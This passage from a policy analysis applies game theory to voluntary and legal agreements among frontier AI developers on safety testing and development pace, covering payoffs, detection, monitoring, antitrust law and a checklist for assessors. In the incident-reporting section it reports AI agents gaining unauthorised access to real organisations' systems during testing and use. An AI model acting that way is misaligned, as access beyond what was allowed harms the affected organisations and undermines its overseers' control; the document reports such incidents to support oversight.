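An equilibrium consists of plans, including plans for situations that never occur. If two developers comply because each would retaliate against a breach, neither has to retaliate, and an observer sees the same behaviour as if each had slowed down for its own reasons. Even years of joint restraint would leave the two explanations hard to separate. An assessor has to look for occasions when they predict different conduct:

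| What happens | If restraint is only in the developer's own interest | If an agreement is working |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has solved its own safety problem, and its rivals are still holding back | It resumes | It keeps holding back for as long as the terms require |
| A rival gains customers or a technical lead without breaking the terms | It holds back only while its own risk justifies the cost | It keeps holding back |
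| A rival openly breaks the terms | It carries on as before, unless its own costs and benefits have changed | It carries out the agreed response, which may mean resuming |

A developer's restraint is valuable evidence when it continues while a rival visibly gains. If the rival is keeping to the same terms, this restraint suggests that the developer values the agreement. Continued restraint while the rival ignores the terms suggests instead that the developer would have held back without an agreement. Such a developer is a reliable partner, but the rival may conclude that it can defect without consequences.

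Anthropic may have twice held back when its rivals did not. In one case, Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back Mythos, one of its most capable models, from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay began the same month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so the company apparently gave up some of its lead to show restraint it was no longer promising. But the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own, and he gave it months later.

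The other case is less certain. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If so, Anthropic kept to its training delay while a rival was advancing. Anthropic was also releasing models at the time, so it is hard to tell how far the delay set it back. Neither case is evidence of an agreement with Google, because Google had not agreed to slow down.

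For now, the public record contains no terms on development speed that a developer could keep or break. Without such terms, an assessor can't tell whether a company that resumes training is defecting or has finished its safety work. Even a minimum wait between models would help, as long as rivals could see when it began and ended.

January 2027 will provide a small test of whether a tacit agreement exists. Suppose an assessor considers private interest and a tacit agreement equally likely, which is a high estimate for an agreement. Suppose also that a developer acting alone has a 90% chance of starting training as soon as it meets its own standard, while one in an agreement has a 30% chance if its rivals are still holding back (illustrative figures). If Anthropic met its standard and started promptly, the probability of an agreement would fall to 25%. If it met its standard and still waited,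 the probability would rise to about 88%. But a delay caused by unfinished security work would be almost no evidence either way, so the assessor would need the outside evaluators to report whether Anthropic had met the standard.

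## Changing an agreement so that it holds

If an agreement fails a test, the drafter can change the terms and run the test again. In the running example with liability, joint testing passes the deviation test, but each developer needs to be 75% confident that the other will comply. The drafter can lower that figure by increasing the benefit of complying or reducing the benefit of defecting.

### Terms that change the payoffs

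The amounts in this table are illustrative expected values, so they already allow for the chance that a defector escapes punishment.

| Change to the running example | R | T | P | S | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 75% |
| Penalty of 2 for skipping alone | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 60% |
| Penalty of 2 for any skipping | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Penalty of 3 for any skipping | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 38% |
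| Liability of 4 applies even when both skip | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Tests become cheaper by 2 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| New government contract worth 4, for testers only | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| Guaranteed payoff of 5 for testing alone | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 33% |

A penalty of 2 whenever a developer skips testing cuts T to 6 and P to 4. Guessing wrong about the rival then lowers a developer's payoff by 4 whether the rival tests or skips, so the threshold is 50%. A penalty above 2 makes compliance risk-dominant, and with a penalty above 6, a developer does better by testing even if its rival skips. A penalty that applies only to a lone defector does less, because it leaves P at 6.

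Fines have to be large to matter to frontier developers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A developer that released a model 30 days early would owe at most $30 million, which is probably too little to deter a company that plans to spend $1 billion on outside evaluation. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, so the maximum grows with the company.

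Under a licensing system, a developer that skips the tests cannot lawfully release its model, so it loses the head start that made skipping them attractive. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before release. If a licence covers only releases, a developer can still lawfully use an untested model internally.

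In the running example, neither developer is liable if both skip. A law could keep them liable whatever the industry's custom. P would then fall from 6 to 2, which would lower the threshold as much as a new penalty of 2 for any skipping. The draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Cutting the cost of tests has the same effect on the threshold as a fine equal to the cut, and nobody has to catch a defector. A government could provide the tests or pay for them. But if the tests are cheaper because they are less thorough, they may remove less of the danger, which reduces the benefit of running them.

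A government can also buy only from developers that test. In the table, two testers share the new contract and a lone tester gets all of it, so the reward is largest when the other developer doesn't test, which is when a developer most needs it. Such a contract has no effect on a developer that doesn't sell to that government.

Raising S, the payoff to a developer that tests while its rival skips testing, above 4 makes compliance risk-dominant without punishing anyone. A fund could guarantee this payoff and would pay nothing as long as both developers tested. However, it would need proof that the rival had skipped testing and enough money to make the guarantee believable. With five labs that all depend on one another, a single breach would leave the fund owing 5 to each of the other four.

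*The IAEA Solution*, which models a race between states, finds that a leader can't use cash to keep a laggard out of the race. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and the laggard foresees this. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. When the prize for winning is high, sharing works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

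### Terms that shorten the detection lag

In the version without liability, the belief threshold was 30% with a detection lag of one quarter and 89% with a lag of four. Faster detection can therefore help as much as a large fine, but each way of monitoring misses some breaches:

| Method | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Test results, internal use of models, how the company treats warnings | Developers that don't admit them; systems outside their access |
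| Compute monitoring | Large concentrations of chips and, with good access, large training runs | Whether a developer ran its safety tests; better methods that need little computing |
| Incident reporting | Failures that somebody noticed and understood | Breaches that have caused no visible harm |

The lag ends when the rivals learn of a breach, which may be long after an evaluator does. An evaluator that finds a skipped test doesn't shorten the lag if it needs the company's permission to publish. The agreement should therefore require evaluators to tell every party, by a fixed date, whether each developer ran the tests and acted on the results. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Can Say No?* that outside evaluators can warn but have no authority to stop anything, so the agreement must also specify what happens after a bad report.

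Compute monitoring suits only some pacing agreements. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies could limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Chip records are mainly useful for checking limits on computing power.

Chip records can also mislead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, Nvidia's sales records did not show who was using the chips. Licences can overstate how many chips buyers have received. By 11 May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped as of that month.

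A company can report an incident only once its staff recognise it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A duty to report within days would not have helped much before then. Still, one company's report can help others find their own failures sooner. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and later a fourth.

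### Terms for joining, starting and leaving

A minimum-participation clause makes it safe to sign. With two developers, if A signs and B doesn't, A has no duty to test and gets 6 instead of 0. But the clause does not ensure compliance. Once both have signed, each still needs to be 75% confident that the other will run the tests.

The minimum number of signatories can also be too high or too low. If five labs each have an independent 90% chance of signing, there is a 59% chance that all five sign and a 92% chance that at least four do. Requiring all five also gives the last lab bargaining power. Each of the other four gains 4 a quarter from the agreement, so the last lab could demand concessions worth almost 16 a quarter. A minimum of three is too low if testing benefits the labs only when all five take part, because the agreement could start with three labs that each gain 0.

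Starting with a small group avoids waiting for everyone, and Weber's experiment suggests that a group can keep cooperating as it grows slowly. But the founders have to keep to the agreement until the others join. If five labs all depend on one another, founders get 0 until everyone has joined and 10 a quarter after that. With a discount factor of 0.8 a quarter, starting is worth 32 to a founder if the others take two quarters to join and 25.6 if they take three, compared with 30 for skipping throughout. The founders therefore do better by starting only if the others join within two quarters.

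Small reciprocal steps let developers learn about each other before they risk much. Suppose A and B first hold a trial in which every payoff is a tenth of its usual size, then decide whether to run the full set of tests. A thinks B will either reciprocate, running the trial test and then the full set if A also ran the trial, or skip both. A loses at most 0.6 by joining the trial, and if B reciprocates, A gets 10 in the second stage instead of 6. A should join if it thinks B is at least 12.5% likely to reciprocate, far below the 75% it would need without a trial.

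The gain disappears if an unreliable B would also run the trial, to win A's trust before skipping the full tests. A would then learn nothing from the trial and again need 75% confidence. Each step should therefore require a sacrifice large enough that an unreliable developer would probably refuse it, but small enough that a reliable one could survive being cheated. The parties may also stop at a step that requires little sacrifice and call it an agreement.

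Rosenbacke and colleagues favour starting small. They examined fifty older control mechanisms, from football referees to requirements for a second signature, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They propose that a lab first publish who can stop a project, then sign a contract giving an outsider that power, and finally accept a law. One weakness of this evidence is that it covers mechanisms people still remember, so it probably leaves out small beginnings that led nowhere.

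An exit clause with notice lets a developer in trouble leave openly. During the notice period, the others still benefit from its compliance and can plan their response. But the clause can fail because a secret breach is worth more to the developer than an announced exit. In the version without liability, a developer that gives one quarter's notice gets 10 for that quarter and 6 a quarter afterwards, which is worth 34. If it cheats secretly and its rival takes four quarters to find out, it gets 47.7. The agreement therefore needs a penalty, such as forfeiting a deposit, that applies to secret breaches but not to announced exits. Notice can also start the race early if everyone uses the period to prepare, and the unravelling described earlier can begin before anyone has left.

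### Why a joint slowdown is legally riskier than shared testing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some of these agreements as illegal in themselves, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a coordinated pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, a classic violation. Holland & Knight warn that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court treats as illegal in itself.

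Shared testing carries less antitrust risk because developers can design tests together and still decide separately what to build and when to release it. Uncertainty about the law may still discourage them from testing together. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

Existing protections follow the same line:

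- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts qualifying joint research and testing under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output.
- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the exchange of information about cyber threats and defences. Whether this covers AI safety research is uncertain.
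- The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration and state how it would apply the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that agency guidance can persuade a court in a private lawsuit but concerns only the agencies' own enforcement.

General guidelines on collaboration among competitors once offered more certainty, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that a consultation on new guidelines closed in May 2026 and that no replacement has followed.

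Amodei's essay proposed "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" for some forms of coordination on pacing. The talks for which OpenAI said it needed no waiver appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Amodei and OpenAI can both be right, since testing may need no waiver while a joint limit on speed does.

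On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and other leaders' replies as acceptance. Those statements set no terms on speed, so an agreement may be hard to prove. But even a weak case gives lawyers a reason to discourage talks that might help developers trust each other.

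The risk of an antitrust lawsuit can also change the game. If joint compliance exposes each developer to an expected loss of 3, R falls from 10 to 7 in the running example. T is still 8, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Officials are sceptical of a broad exemption. Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many thought guidance would be useful.

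Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower protection, for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable says lawmakers have reportedly added it to the annual defence bill. The proposal as described would not cover a slowdown. Felstead's suggestion would go further, allowing limits on output if they demonstrably reduce risk, last for a limited time and are subject to review.

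### Whether safety agreements protect incumbents

The leading developers may use safety rules to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether an exemption would strengthen the largest firms. This could happen because a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it, according to AI Central.

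Fixed costs are one reason to take the objection seriously. If a set of tests costs 2, it takes a fifth of the revenue of a developer earning 10 and all the revenue of one earning 2. If a limit on speed lets every developer improve its models by the same amount each year, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the limit lasts. A contributor to the Chamber's discussion adds that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

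One response is to exempt smaller developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the proposed FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold protects newcomers until they approach the frontier, but it would miss a dangerous model that needed less computing. Public funding for the tests would reduce the fixed cost to developers without exempting such models.

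Another reply is to take control of the terms away from the companies that benefit. An outside body can set the threshold, and the agreement can admit any developer that meets published conditions. A common threshold also does less to preserve the current ranking of developers than a common speed limit does, since those behind can catch up until they reach it. These changes make the founders' motives matter less, though they don't prove that the motives are good. If a founder rejects all of them, its refusal is better evidence for the critics than any statement would be.

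Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that companies can cooperate legitimately on safety without an exemption from antitrust law. This largely answers the antitrust objection to sharing tests and threat reports, because the companies keep competing on everything else. But his argument gives them no way to slow down together, so anyone who thinks a slowdown is necessary has to ask the government to impose it.

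### Voluntary terms and binding law

A law can apply penalties to developers that never signed anything, and developers that obey it don't need to agree with one another. By December 2026 several jurisdictions had passed laws on frontier AI. Tam, in *United States*, summarises the state laws:

| Law | When it applies | Main requirements | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Developers that don't put models on the EU market |
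| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, for the main duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report incidents | Smaller developers |
| Illinois's audit requirement | From 2028 | Annual independent audits of compliance | Every developer until 2028 |

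None of these laws limits the speed of development or requires rivals to pass the same test before release. They also have little power over a developer in China that trains and uses its models there.

Leaving one developer out can undermine a stricter law. In the five-lab example, E faces no liability and gets 12 by skipping tests alone. Under a voluntary agreement, the other four can respond by skipping too, which cuts E's payoff to 6. If a law forces those four to keep testing, they can't respond this way, and E gets 12 every quarter. A government can give E a reason to test again by closing its market to untested models, if access to that market is worth more than 2 to E. The EU AI Act uses market access in this way, since it applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based.

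The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier safety. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Democrats won both chambers in November, and by early December Congress had three serious proposals: SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a new regulator with power to block dangerous models. SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with pacing. It would let a government centre require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and on the inputs to development.

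Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. The White House accord reached its first target date in about three months. Voluntary terms can therefore be useful while a law is pending, especially if they produce evidence such as evaluators' reports and dated test records. They are a poor substitute for a law when one developer has a negative deviation margin and nobody can persuade it to sign.

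### A checklist for assessors

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Two developers could behave differently and both claim to comply |
| Unilateral deviation | At least one developer gains from a full or partial breach under a plausible estimate of its payoffs |
| Detection | Rivals would learn of a breach too late for their response to deter it |
| Mutual doubt | A developer's confidence in its rival is below its belief threshold |
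| Many developers | Each lab looks reliable, but the chance that enough of them comply together is too low |
| Departure | One forced exit makes the next exit worthwhile |
| Past conduct | The developers have kept only promises that required little sacrifice |
| Legal position | Compliance invites antitrust damages, or a competitor beyond the law's reach can take the compliers' customers |
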